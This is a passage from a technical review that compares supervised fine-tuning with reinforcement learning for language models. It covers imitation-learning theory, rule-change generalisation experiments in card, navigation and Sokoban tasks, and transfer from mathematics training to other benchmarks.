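RL does include the weights, but only for actions that the policy tries. If a policy makes a choice worth $v$ correctly with probability $p$, raising the raw score of the right option increases the expected reward at a rate of $v\,p(1-p)$. For the large choice at $p = 0.01$ this is 0.99, against 0.25 for a small choice at $p = 0.5$, so RL pushes harder on the large choice. At $p = 0.001$ the figure for the large choice drops to 0.1, and RL pushes harder on the small one, whereas SFT still pushes the large choice with a strength of 0.999.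 The RL figures are also averages, and a method such as GRPO, which gives one score to a whole run, needs many runs to identify which choice produced the reward of 100.

DAgger changes where the training situations come from but still counts all disagreements with the expert equally. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, illustrate the danger with a car near a cliff edge. Once the car goes over, the expert keeps the wheel straight, which is easy to copy. A learner that drives off the cliff immediately could therefore agree with the expert almost all the time.

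Their alternative, AggreVaTe, measures the costs directly. The current policy runs until a randomly chosen step and tries an action, then the expert takes over until the end. The trainer records the total cost from that action onward and fits the next policy to choose actions with low recorded costs. These recorded costs are estimates of the $Q^E$ in the lemma.

AggreVaTe also has a weakness, which Ross and Bagnell explain with two roads. One is short and narrow with cliffs on both sides, and the other is longer but safe. The narrow road scores well because the expert can drive it quickly, so the learner will choose it even if it cannot stay on the road and eventually falls. Ordinary SFT would fail in the same way, because the expert's runs all take the short route. RL lets the learner finish its own runs, so its falls count against the narrow road. This seems to be an advantage whenever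 a weaker model learns from a much stronger one, because the teacher's best plan may not suit the student.

### Is a copied policy short-sighted?

A myopic policy gives too little weight to the later results of its actions. SFT can look myopic by design because its loss scores each action separately and does not measure what happens next.

SFT can teach far-sighted behaviour even though its loss scores each action separately. If an expert sacrifices something now for a gain in a month, the sacrifice is in the record, and a learner that copies it gets the gain. Fitting each action also fits the whole run, because a run's probability is the product of the probabilities of its actions and of the environment's responses, and the learner does not control the responses. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) accordingly treats cloning as a way of estimating the expert's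 distribution over complete runs. A perfect copy takes every action with the expert's probabilities, so it earns the same reward on average over any horizon and is short-sighted only if the expert was.

RL does not guarantee foresight either. Many RL systems discount later rewards, multiplying them by a fixed factor for each step of delay. Suppose an action costs 1 now and brings in 3 after 30 steps. With a factor of 0.95, the later reward counts as only 0.64, so a policy that maximises the discounted total does not take the action. With a factor of 0.99, the reward counts as 2.2, and the policy takes it. Training on a reward that covers only the current day ignores later days altogether. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026), such training raised a daily stock-ordering score in a simulated wholesale business but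 lowered the profit for the quarter.

Even with the right reward, RL can produce a short-sighted policy if training does not credit the reward to the action that produced it. For example, an early purchase may affect the final profit by much less than the chance variation between runs. The policy may then learn about quick, visible effects long before it learns about slow ones. Under either supervised or reinforcement fine-tuning, a policy that cannot see its own earlier actions may be unable to tell their delayed results from outside events.

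In the 20-choice example, SFT takes no account of the size of a choice's consequences, whether they arrive immediately or a year later. This is slightly different from myopia, but can look like it in practice, because decisions with large delayed effects tend to be rare, so a policy can get most of them wrong and keep a high copying score. To distinguish insensitivity to size from myopia, an experiment would have to keep the size of a consequence fixed and vary only its delay.

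### Experts who know more than the learner

A learner cannot copy an expert perfectly when the expert acted on information the learner cannot see. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) studies this with a padlock game. The experts in the training data know the code and always open the lock at the first attempt. In a five-bit version, three bits of the code are the same every time and two change at random. A learner that cannot see the code can copy the three fixed bits but must guess the other two, so its first attempt succeeds one time in four. More demonstrations would not help, because none contains the information the learner lacks.

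What happens after a wrong guess is worse. The experts never failed, so in the training data every bit that someone entered was correct. A model that has learned this pattern can treat its own guess as evidence of what the code is. Ortega and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call such errors delusions. Let $c$ be the hidden fact, $h$ the history so far and $\pi_c$ an expert who knows $c$. A model that treats an action $a$ as evidence updates its estimate of $c$ by

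$$P(c\mid h,a)\ \propto\ P(c\mid h)\,\pi_c(a\mid h)$$

This is correct when an expert chose the action, because the expert sets a bit to 1 only if the code has a 1 there. If the model set the bit at random, the probability that the code has a 1 there is still one half, and the estimate should remain $P(c\mid h)$ until the lock responds. But the formula would make the model certain that its own guess was right. Ortega and colleagues conclude that a model must treat its own actions as interventions, which provide evidence only through their effects. They add that the problem disappears when no hidden factor influenced the expert, and that it may not matter much in many domains.

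In the padlock experiments, further training on the model's own outputs reduced the delusion. This fits the explanation, because the model's own runs include wrong guesses that leave the lock shut. RL also trains on such runs and scores the failures. It cannot reveal the code, but it can reward a policy for trying another combination after a wrong guess, which experts never needed to demonstrate.

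A version of this problem arises when a language model copies the actions of a stronger model whose reasoning is private. Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned a model on tool calls from other models' profitable runs, and the loss on held-out tokens fell from 0.499 to 0.273. Yet 17 of 24 test runs ended early, and none beat the run it was continuing. They consider the missing reasoning one plausible explanation, though many of the failures were malformed tool calls.

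### When longer tasks do not make copying worse

Foster and colleagues reopened the question of whether copying errors must compound. They study cloning with the log loss, which is the ordinary SFT loss. Let $n$ be the number of expert runs in the training data, $R$ the largest total reward a run can earn, and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies among which the learner can choose. If the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the cloned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

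$$J(\pi_E) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The horizon does not appear in the bound because the proof counts runs instead of steps. The learner and the expert visit the same situations until their first disagreement, so the chance that a run contains a disagreement is the same whichever one acts. A run with a disagreement loses at most $R$. The log loss controls the share of such runs. For a fixed number of expert runs, that share need not rise as the runs get longer, because each longer run also supplies more examples.

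This is compatible with the older bound. With an error rate of 0.001 per step, up to one in ten 100-step runs can contain a disagreement. If the reward for each step is up to 1, the loss is at most 10 under either calculation. If the runs grow to 1,000 steps and the share with a disagreement stays at one in ten, the maximum loss rises to 100, which is linear growth. With the same share but a single reward of 0 or 1 at the end of each run, as in much RL on reasoning, the loss is at most 0.1 whatever the length.

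The result depends on several assumptions, and language models meet some of them better than others.

- **The expert is among the policies the learner can represent.** This fails in the padlock game, and it may fail when a small model copies a large one. If even the best available policy makes errors at a fixed rate per step, standard guarantees for cloning grow with the horizon again.
- **The same parameters serve every step.** Language models satisfy this. With separate parameters for each step, the set of possible policies grows with the horizon, and the quadratic growth can return.
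- **The expert is consistent.** Human writers are not, and neither are models that sample their answers. The loss then shrinks only with $\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes about four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. If every step can earn a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the horizon.

Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, no method that queries the expert as it learns can improve on these rates for all classes of policy. Such queries can still help in particular cases. In one example they construct, the expert's first action is very hard to copy, but a mistake there is easy to correct at the second step. DAgger learns the correction quickly, whereas plain cloning has to learn the difficult first action.

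Their experiments mostly agree with the theory. When they trained small networks to copy experts at a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the loss did not grow noticeably with the horizon once they had normalised the reward. It did grow when a small language model had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order. They attribute this growth to the expert, which has to be more complex to handle longer sequences. Longer reasoning may well be harder to copy for the same reason. The theory compares a copy only with its expert, so it sets no limit on how far RL could outperform both.

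### When checking is easier than producing

Swamy and colleagues ask why RL should help at all when models are trained on human preferences. One approach trains the policy directly on people's choices between pairs of answers. The RL approach first trains a reward model on the same choices, then uses it to score new answers from the policy. This adds no information about what people want, since the new scores come from a model of the old data. Swamy and colleagues prove that both approaches produce the same policy if the reward models and the policies can express the same set of preferences and training finds the best solution in each case.

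In practice they did not. The experiments used Pythia models, a family of open language models, to summarise online posts. Both approaches used the same starting model, human choices and training loss, but in one of them a reward model ranked 25 new summaries for each post, and the policy then trained on the best and the worst. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the summaries from the policy trained this way by 10 to 12 percentage points at every dataset size tested. Nearly tripling the training set by adding posts made almost no difference, so the number of new samples does not seem to explain the gap.

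Their preferred explanation is that checking an answer is often simpler than producing one. A few successful routes through a maze are enough to teach a learner that a correct route reaches the exit without passing through walls. To learn the policy directly, it would need to know which way to turn in every cell. If training needs fewer examples to find simple rules, a reward model can learn the check from limited data, and RL then only has to search among policies that score well on it.

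If this explanation is right, the advantage should vanish when checking an output is as hard as producing it. Two experiments tested this. In one, the summaries were only two words long, so there was little to plan, and the gain fell to about one percentage point at most. In the other, the reward was the overlap between a summary and a reference written by a person, and the gain disappeared. Checking a summary this way requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows the reference can write it out.

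These tests are persuasive for summarisation, but neither of the approaches they compare is SFT on demonstrations. RL with a fixed check also has a more direct advantage, because the check can supply information that the demonstrations lack. For example, a program that adds up the cards in General Points can check equations that appear in no demonstration. Swamy and colleagues expect a larger gap in tasks that need longer planning, but they did not test any.

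### What a verifier adds as solutions get longer

In *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) study how performance changes as a model gets more tokens to solve a problem, without assuming that checking a solution is easier to learn than producing one. Their reward is 0 for each token until the correct solution appears and 1 for each token after that, up to a limit of $H$ tokens. If the limit is 1,000 tokens, a solution that appears after 300 earns about 700.

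They compare methods that learn from $n$ correct expert solutions with methods that learn from $n$ of the model's own attempts and their rewards. Under their conditions, any method that learns from expert solutions can fall short of the best expert by an amount of order $H/\sqrt{n}$, while a simple method with a verifier falls short by at most order $H/n$. Ignoring constants, these amounts are 32 and 1 when $H$ and $n$ are both 1,024, and 64 and 1 when both are 4,096.

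One condition is that the original model's solutions vary widely in how quickly they reach the answer. Copying has the slower rate because the learner has to reproduce the whole mixture of short and rambling solutions, which is the same difficulty that Foster and colleagues found with inconsistent experts. A reward shows the learner which solutions to prefer.

The other condition is that the original model has a reasonable chance of producing a solution clearly better than its average. The guaranteed bound for the verifier method is inversely proportional to this chance. For Llama models on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, about a quarter of the correct solutions were good enough, so the chance is roughly a quarter of the model's accuracy. On problems that the model solves 5% of the time, the bound is about 80 times larger than if the chance were 100%, and on problems that it never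 solves there is no guarantee.

The experiments support the theory, but only partly for RL. In an artificial task with GPT-2 XL, an older language model, RL nearly matched the expert over a wide range of token limits while SFT fell further behind. When Setlur and colleagues made the original model's solutions more uniform, SFT did better than RL. On MATH, instead of running RL, they had a trained verifier choose the best of several answers, and compared this with SFT on sequences of failed attempts ending in a correct one. The verifier method was about eight times as efficient in tokens and six times in training data, but SFT again did better on problems whose solutions varied little. A verifier available at test time can reject bad answers, whereas a policy trained with RL has to avoid them without help.

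The theorem also limits how far the expert may differ from the original model, so it does not cover SFT on solutions from a much stronger model, a common way to train small reasoning models. Setlur and colleagues tested one such model, s1, and found that using a verifier to choose among short answers outperformed it for the same number of tokens. All of these guarantees apply to new problems of the same kind as the training problems, so they do not cover changes of rule or subject.

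## Experiments that change the rules after training

These guarantees do not cover what happens when the rules of a task change. Chu and colleagues tested this by training a model under one rule, stating a different rule in the test prompt, and recording how often the model still succeeded.

They used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model from Meta that accepts text and images. They first used SFT to teach the model the required answer format, then trained one copy of the resulting model with more SFT and another with RL, using PPO.

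### A card game and a walk through a city

The first task was GeneralPoints, the card game with a target of 24. In training the king counts as 10, so one correct answer for the hand K, 4, 2, 8 is 10 + 4 + 2 + 8 = 24. In the test the jack, queen and king count as 11, 12 and 13. The same sum then comes to 27, and one correct answer is 13 × 2 − 8 ÷ 4 = 24. Every test hand contains at least one face card, so the new rule always applies.

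The other task, V-IRL, uses real street views. The model navigates to a destination by following written directions such as "turn left to face east" and "move forward until you reach the next intersection". In training, it turns by naming a compass direction, such as "northwest". In the test, it has to use relative commands, such as "left" or "slightly right". Both tasks come in a text version and an image version.

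A checking program responds to each answer, and the model can try again with its earlier attempts and the program's responses in its prompt. It gets up to five attempts at a hand of cards, which counts as solved if any attempt is correct. In V-IRL it gets two attempts at each step and a reward for each correct action, and it moves on only after getting the step right. Errors therefore can't compound, because a wrong turn never takes the model down the wrong street. V-IRL tests whether a model can use new commands, but not whether it can recover from its own mistakes.

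### Results under the new rules

In all four comparisons, RL raised performance under the new rule and further SFT lowered it.

| Task | What the score counts | Shared start | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | Hands solved | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, images | Hands solved | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | Correct steps | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | Correct steps | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

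The navigation scores look high partly because they count single steps. As a rough guide, if errors were independent, a model that got 91.8% of steps right would finish a ten-step route without a mistake about 43% of the time, compared with 12% for a model that got 80.8% right. A model at 45% would almost never do so. In the image version, neither method completed more than 1% of whole routes under the new rule.

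The SFT score of 1.3% is lower than picking commands at random would give, which suggests a systematic error. Chu and colleagues give an example in which the prompt allows only relative turns and the model answers "northwest". A model that always made this mistake would score close to zero even if it could still follow a route. The sample routes all begin with a turn, and two wrong attempts end the episode, so such a model would probably never reach the straight stretches where "forward" is correct under both rules.

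RL's gains in the card game are small. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, later rebuilt Chu and colleagues' experiment and tested on 234 hands. The original text scores are consistent with a test of that size, in which case RL would have raised the number of solved hands from 27 to 35 and SFT would have lowered it to 8. Chance could easily explain the gain of eight hands, but it is a much less likely explanation for the drop under SFT.

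Two details of the set-up may also have affected the scores. Chu and colleagues gave both copies the same amount of computation, including that used to generate RL's outputs. By their formula, RL in the card game uses three times as much computation per training token as SFT, so the SFT copy trained on about three times as much text. If longer SFT makes a model less flexible, matching the methods by computation puts SFT at a disadvantage. Also, the sample test prompts in the appendix give the new card values at the top but still count face cards as 10 in the description of the output format. This may be a slip in the appendix. Lin and colleagues used prompts that insert the same rule in both places and saw a similar collapse under SFT, so the inconsistency cannot be the main cause.

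### Changing the images instead of the rule

Chu and colleagues also kept the rules fixed and changed what the model saw. They trained it on black suits and tested it on red ones. RL raised success from 23.6% to 41.2%, and SFT lowered it to 13.7%. For navigation, they trained it on routes in New York and tested it on 18 routes in nine cities around the world. RL raised success from 16.7% to 77.8%, above the previous best of 44.0%, while SFT lowered it to 11.1%. These percentages correspond to 3 routes at the start, 14 after RL and 2 after SFT, so SFT's decline amounts to a single route.

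RL also made the model better at reading the cards in an image, while SFT made it worse. The reward function deducts 1.5 points when the model misreads the cards, so RL trained recognition directly, although Chu and colleagues describe the improvement as a by-product of RL's generalisation.

SFT performed poorly in the image version of the card game. Chu and colleagues tried ten further SFT runs with different learning rates and different parts of the model frozen, but success under the training rule did not keep rising past 30% in any of them. The image results therefore compare an RL model that learned the task with an SFT model that mostly did not.

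### Feedback rounds and starting points

RL's gain in the card game grew with the number of attempts the model had. With the same total computation, success under the new rule rose by 0.48 percentage points with one round of checking, 2.15 with three, 2.99 with five and 5.99 with ten. RL hardly generalised with a single attempt. Extra rounds give the model both more feedback and more chances at each hand, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

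RL's results also depended on the model it started from. When Chu and colleagues applied RL to the original Llama model without any SFT, every run failed. The model wrote long, unstructured replies, in one case a Python program to search for the answer, and the checker could not find an equation to reward. In the published abstract, Chu and colleagues call SFT essential for effective RL, although they accept that other base models may not need it. RL also failed when it started from a checkpoint that had been through too much SFT. That checkpoint got fewer than 1% of steps right under the new navigation rule, and RL did not restore its performance.

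RL can make generalisation worse when it follows SFT on a narrow set of tasks. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) reports this for agents that work through a computer's command line. After narrow SFT, RL raised scores on the training distribution but lowered them on other benchmarks, whereas after more varied SFT it raised scores on both.

Chu and colleagues considered whether poor training examples caused SFT's failures. Their main SFT runs used only perfect answers, so they tried adding sequences that included wrong attempts and the checker's replies. SFT still did badly under the new rule, and they concluded that memorisation comes from SFT itself and not from its data. But they varied only the attempts and kept the training rule the same throughout. Lin and colleagues later investigated the effect of that fixed rule.

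### A prompt that never varied

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on Sokoban and on the text version of the card game. For the card game, they used 10,000 examples from Chu and colleagues' dataset. For the tests, they renamed the four Sokoban moves, for example with numbers, and changed the values of the face cards.

They found the same failure at first. In most cases, success under new instructions rose briefly during SFT and then fell to nearly zero. They then measured how often an answer was valid under the new instructions, whether or not it solved the problem. A valid Sokoban answer used one of the permitted commands, and a valid card answer used the stated values in a legal equation. Validity started high and fell quickly during training, which means SFT taught the models to stop following new instructions that they had been able to follow.

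Lin and colleagues attribute this to the frozen wording of the training prompts, which lets a model ignore the rule and still do well in training. Their fake-environment test, which marks answers by the old rule, supports this explanation for Llama. After SFT on answers alone, Llama solved 92% of Sokoban puzzles with the usual commands, none with the renamed ones, and 90% in the fake environment. In the card game, it solved 71% of hands under the training rule, none when face cards counted as 5, and 68% in the fake version. Llama had kept its skill but was still applying the old rule. Toy tasks suit this kind of diagnosis because the experimenter knows both rules and can tell whether a wrong answer follows the old one.

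Qwen behaved the same way in Sokoban but not in the card game, where its success rate fell from 61% under the training rule to 23% when face cards counted as 5. It scored only 1% in the fake version, so some other weakness must explain the drop.

If the fixed prompt is the cause, varying it should help. Lin and colleagues replaced the names of the Sokoban moves with four random words in each training example and defined them in the prompt. In the card game, they trained with several sets of face-card values. They kept the ordinary SFT loss. Success with numbered moves in Sokoban rose from zero to about 90% for both models, and scores in the fake environments fell to zero.

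Even with varied prompts, the models failed most hands in the exact test that Chu and colleagues had used, in which face cards count as 11, 12 and 13. Qwen solved 7% and Llama 6%. Both models did much better when face cards counted as 5 or 7, so they had learned to read the rule. They seem to have been unable to calculate with numbers larger than any in their training. Lin and colleagues' claim that varied prompts resolve the failures Chu and colleagues reported is therefore only partly true for the card game.

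### Adding worked reasoning

To handle harder problems, Lin and colleagues trained on examples that included a chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. They compared the results with those from GRPO. The table gives success rates as percentages, with Qwen first and Llama second.

| Training | Sokoban, as trained | Sokoban, numbered moves | Sokoban, large grid and two boxes | Cards, as trained | Cards, faces count as 5 | Cards, faces count as 11–13 | Five cards |
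|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98 / 92 | 0 / 0 | 19 / 8 | 61 / 71 | 23 / 0 | 6 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| SFT, varied prompts | 91 / 91 | 89 / 91 | 9 / 12 | 78 / 82 | 71 / 64 | 7 / 6 | 1 / 0 |
| SFT, CoT | 100 / 99 | 80 / 43 | 28 / 24 | 95 / 96 | 90 / 91 | 86 / 86 | 26 / 18 |
| SFT, CoT and varied prompts | 100 / 99 | 98 / 95 | 40 / 30 | 96 / 97 | 93 / 93 | 89 / 89 | 29 / 23 |
| GRPO after brief SFT | 90 / 43 | 69 / 28 | 10 / 2 | 93 / 92 | 80 / 87 | 80 / 76 | 22 / 37 |

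SFT with both reasoning and varied prompts beat GRPO on every test except the five-card game with Llama. On the rule change from the original study, it reached 89% with both models.

CoT examples worked well in the card game even when the prompt never varied. Success with face cards counted as 11 to 13 rose from 6% to 86% for Qwen and from 0% to 86% for Llama. A fixed prompt therefore does not always lead a model to ignore the rule, possibly because written reasoning restates the card values before using them, which would lead the model to use the rule. CoT examples alone were less reliable in Sokoban. When the new commands were an arbitrary mixture of symbols, numbers and letters, success was only 22% for Qwen and 21% for Llama, compared with nearly 100% for both when CoT examples were combined with varied prompts.

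The best SFT result in the comparison with GRPO depends on an earlier round of RL in another model. Lin and colleagues first trained Qwen3-8B, a newer model, with RL on each task, then sampled 16 answers to each prompt from it and kept the correct ones as CoT examples. The result shows that SFT can pass on reasoning that RL has already improved, and that this reasoning still works when the rule changes, but not that SFT would do as well on examples from people or from a model without that training.

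The GRPO reward in Sokoban was also unusual. The model earned the full reward for matching the search program's move rather than for solving the puzzle, so an equally good alternative counted as wrong. This is closer to imitation by trial and error than to RL on outcomes. Llama solved only 43% of the training puzzles after GRPO, so its low scores on the harder ones are weak evidence about how well RL generalises. The card game is a fairer comparison, because the reward there depended on the equation and both models learned the original task. SFT's lead is also smaller there. Lin and colleagues chose the best checkpoints by their average on the same tests, which inflates the best-checkpoint scores for every method.

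Lin and colleagues also tried to preserve the models' instruction-following by penalising departures from the original model. The strongest penalty on parameter changes raised Llama's success on Sokoban puzzles with numbered moves from zero to 62%, but it also limited how much the model learned, and success on the original puzzles fell from 92% to 77%.

Other work also traces much of SFT's weakness to its data. Hou and colleagues varied the source and quantity of the examples. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) reports that SFT on images and text, with the hardest examples removed, matched or beat GRPO outside its training distribution.

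### Stopping supervised training early

Lin and colleagues saw success under new instructions rise briefly and then collapse. Jin and colleagues studied this pattern more closely in the card game. They saved the model at many points during SFT, tested each checkpoint under the training rule and the new rule, and then ran RL from a range of these checkpoints.

For the Llama model that Chu and colleagues had used, success under the new rule peaked during SFT at about 17.5%, at checkpoint 140 of 1,100. By the end of SFT it was much lower, although performance under the training rule had continued to improve. RL recovered part of the loss but generally did not raise success above the early SFT peak. Jin and colleagues describe this pattern as forgetting during SFT and recovery during RL.

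Two opposing changes seem to produce the peak. By checkpoint 50 the model had learned the answer format. After that it converted face cards to 11, 12 and 13 less and less often, but its arithmetic improved, so it was more likely to find a solution when it did convert them. Success under the new rule rose while the improvement in arithmetic outweighed the drop in conversions, and fell once the model hardly ever used the new values. The decline in validity that Lin and colleagues measured fits this account.

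A series of GRPO runs on Qwen2.5-7B shows how much depends on when RL begins.

| SFT checkpoint | Training rule, before RL | Training rule, after RL | New rule, before RL | New rule, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.1% | 20.6% | 19.7% | 16.7% |
| 800 | 46.6% | 47.7% | 14.1% | 19.7% |
| 1,200 | 61.1% | 60.3% | 17.5% | 12.0% |
| 1,600 | 67.5% | 73.1% | 12.8% | 9.8% |

In Jin and colleagues' main experiments with Llama, RL helped under the new rule only when the model already solved roughly 40% to 80% of hands under the training rule. They attribute this to the balance of rewards. If a model gets nearly every hand right or nearly every hand wrong, its rewards hardly vary and give RL little to learn from, as with GRPO groups whose answers are all right or all wrong.

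The best score under the new rule was 19.7% both before and after RL, which supports the claim that RL restores an earlier ability. But under the training rule, Qwen solved only 20% of hands at checkpoint 100, compared with 48% after RL from checkpoint 800. RL therefore recovered the earlier score under the new rule while keeping what SFT had taught in the meantime. Stopping SFT early would have produced the same score under the new rule, but with less than half the success on the original task.

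Early peaks are also hard to find in practice, because the loss on the training task doesn't show when they occur. A developer would have to test under the new rule, which they may not know in advance. Taking the best of many checkpoints on a test of 234 hands also overstates the peak, since some of the variation is chance. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) found frequent swings in out-of-distribution scores during the fine-tuning of OPT, an older family of language models, but fairly stable scores for the newer OLMo 2.

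The early peak may not be a general feature of SFT. Jin and colleagues report a similar pattern on public benchmarks after SFT on mathematical reasoning, but their detailed tables show that the best "checkpoint" was the model before any fine-tuning, so SFT reduced the average from the start. Ren and colleagues found that during SFT on long reasoning examples, performance on other subjects could dip and then recover with further training.

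### Rewording, recombination and distance

In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) tested the effect of rewording an instruction without changing the rule. Choi trained models to judge whether a passage answers a search query, using one fixed instruction in each run, then measured how much their performance varied across paraphrases. SFT reduced this variation by 54% to 71% in Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, but there was no clear change at 8 billion.

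This does not contradict the frozen-prompt explanation. A model that ignores its instructions gives the same answer however someone words them, so it is robust to paraphrases but fails when the task changes. A developer who tested only paraphrases could wrongly conclude that the model would also adapt to a changed task.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) kept the rules and vocabulary the same and tested models on new combinations. In SCAN, one of their four benchmarks, a model that has learned "jump twice" and "turn left" separately must translate "jump twice and turn left" into the actions JUMP JUMP LTURN. They compared SFT with GRPO on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, again giving the RL models some SFT first.

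GRPO did better on every test, but usually only slightly. With a simple right-or-wrong reward, the largest gains came on SCAN sequences longer than those in training, where success rose from 11.9% to 18.5% with Llama and from 18.4% to 22.7% with Qwen. On the other seven tests, the gains ranged from 0.3 to 4.0 percentage points. A more detailed reward, which gave partial credit for the right actions and the right structure, raised Llama's score on long SCAN sequences to 23.4% but made little difference overall. The best model still failed on more than three quarters of the long sequences.

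Fu and Liu also examined the wrong answers on two of the benchmarks. Those from SFT models contained more of the three-token sequences common in the training data, which suggests that the models reused familiar fragments when they faced a new combination. This is a milder form of memorisation than applying an obsolete rule. On long SCAN sequences, the SFT model's first answer was correct 11.0% of the time, against 18.6% for GRPO with the simple reward. When each model had ten tries, both found a correct answer for 23.8% of the problems, so GRPO mainly made the correct answer more likely to come first.

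Testing a model on a single new rule does not show how quickly a skill fades as tasks become less familiar. *The Generalization Spectrum* (2026) arranges its tests by their distance from the training problems. It compares RL and SFT models that do equally well on the closest problems, with about 60% success. RL's gains shrank with distance but remained positive, while those of SFT fell to around zero or below. This supports the original claim over a wider range than the card game does. However, the SFT models trained on reference solutions, and Lin and colleagues found that the content of the examples can change the result.

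Rule-change experiments also make adaptation easier by stating the new rule in the prompt. A model that reads "K counts as 13" has all the information it needs, so if it fails, the problem is in following instructions or in arithmetic. Outside such games, an agent often has to work out from the results of its own actions that something has changed. Neither the card game nor V-IRL tests that ability.

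## Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere

Testing a model in subjects it wasn't trained on requires broader generalisation than a rule-change test, where the model is still playing the same game. The training subject is usually mathematics, because a program can check the answers. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, surveyed more than 20 released models and then trained one base model with both methods.

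The researchers sorted twelve benchmarks into three groups of four. The first is mathematics. The second, "other reasoning", covers graduate-level science (GPQA), programming (LiveCodeBench), planning (ACPBench) and medical examinations (HeadQA). The third, "non-reasoning", covers questions about a passage (CoQA), common sense about time (MC-TACO), following instructions (IFEval) and spotting made-up content (HaluEval).

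### A survey of released models

To compare models with different starting points, Huan and colleagues defined a transferability index. For each group $g$ of benchmarks they averaged the relative gains over the model's own base:

$$G_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{b \in g}\Big(\frac{s_b}{s_b^{0}} - 1\Big), \qquad \mathrm{TI}_g = 100\times\frac{G_g}{G_{\text{math}}}$$

Here $s_b$ is the tuned model's score on benchmark $b$, $s_b^{0}$ is its base model's score, and $n_g$ is the number of benchmarks in the group. If a model improves by 50% in mathematics and 10% in the other group, its index is 20. A negative index means the model improved in mathematics and got worse in the other group.

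In the published breakdown, all nine SFT models have a negative index on non-reasoning tasks, while five of the six RL models have a positive one. Most models of both kinds have a positive index on other reasoning tasks.

The survey cannot isolate the effect of the training method, because the two kinds of model also differ in their data and starting points. Seven of the nine SFT models began as instruction-tuned models, whereas every RL model began as a base model. Instruction-tuned models start with higher scores on tests such as IFEval, so their scores can fall further. OpenThinker2-7B, an SFT model, and SimpleRL-7B, an RL model, end with similar IFEval scores of 47.7 and 48.4. But OpenThinker2-7B's starting model scored 80.0, so its result counts as a fall of 32 points, while SimpleRL-7B's starting model scored 47.4, so its result counts as a gain of one point.

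The index also exaggerates small changes to very low scores. The highest non-reasoning index in the survey is 104.5, for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model after RL. It comes from CoQA rising from 0.3 to 1.3 and HaluEval from 1.1 to 2.1, while scores on the other two benchmarks fell slightly.

### One base model, trained both ways

The controlled experiment is better evidence. Huan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 47,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, they used solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and kept only those with correct answers. They trained one SFT model on solutions from Qwen3-32B's "thinking" mode, which include long visible reasoning, and another on its direct solutions. For RL, they used GRPO with a reward for correct answers.

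The table gives average scores for each group, recomputed from the individual benchmarks, and IFEval on its own.

| Benchmarks | Base model | SFT, thinking | SFT, direct | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 44.1 | 51.0 |
| Non-reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 53.2 |
| IFEval alone | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |

The published table lists RL's average for other reasoning as 60.0, but the four scores in that row average 51.0, so RL leads the better SFT model by about 6 points instead of 15. The table also lists a higher index for RL in this group, 79.6 to 68.6, but recalculating it from the listed scores gives about 84 for RL and 86 for SFT on thinking solutions.

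That near-tie is mostly due to one benchmark, ACPBench. The base model scored 10.7 on its multiple-choice planning questions, and all three trained models scored between 65 and 70. A score that low on multiple-choice questions suggests that the base model often failed to give an answer the scorer could read, so much of the gain may come from better formatting. Without ACPBench, the index is about 15 for RL and roughly zero for SFT on thinking solutions. RL raised the programming score from 29.7 to 40.6, while SFT lowered it to 21.9 with thinking solutions and 23.5 with direct ones.

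The difference is clearest on the non-reasoning tasks. The index can mislead here too, because it divides by the gain in mathematics. The SFT model trained on direct solutions kept more of its original performance than the one trained on thinking solutions. Its index is lower, at −250 compared with −41, only because it learned less mathematics.

Some of the decline under SFT may come from the model writing out its reasoning before it answers. One sample prompt asks for a resignation email and tells the model to repeat the request first, with nothing before it. The RL model does so. The SFT model begins "Okay, so I need to write an email" and then repeats itself for thousands of tokens. Qwen's own finished version of the 14B model behaves similarly on these benchmarks, scoring 90.5 on IFEval with thinking switched off and 42.9 with it on. A model can therefore score about 42 on IFEval with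 thinking on even if it follows instructions well with thinking off. Written-out reasoning does not obviously explain the equally low score after SFT on direct solutions.

The experiment used the same base model and questions for SFT and RL, but the SFT runs had a learning rate 50 times that of the RL run, and RL produced 16 answers each time it used a question. Huan and colleagues did not test whether longer or larger SFT runs would change the result. They also compared a second pair of models, trained on 232,000 questions from several subjects, and found the same pattern on IFEval, where the RL model scored 72.0 and the SFT model scored 31.7.

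### How far the models moved

Huan and colleagues also measured how much training had changed the model's hidden states, which are the numbers each layer computes as the model reads and writes. They projected these states onto the two directions in which they varied most, then measured how far the average position had moved from the base model's.

| Average shift in hidden states | SFT, thinking | SFT, direct | RL |
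|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 19.2 | 21.4 | 8.5 |
| Other reasoning | 6.7 | 10.9 | 3.5 |
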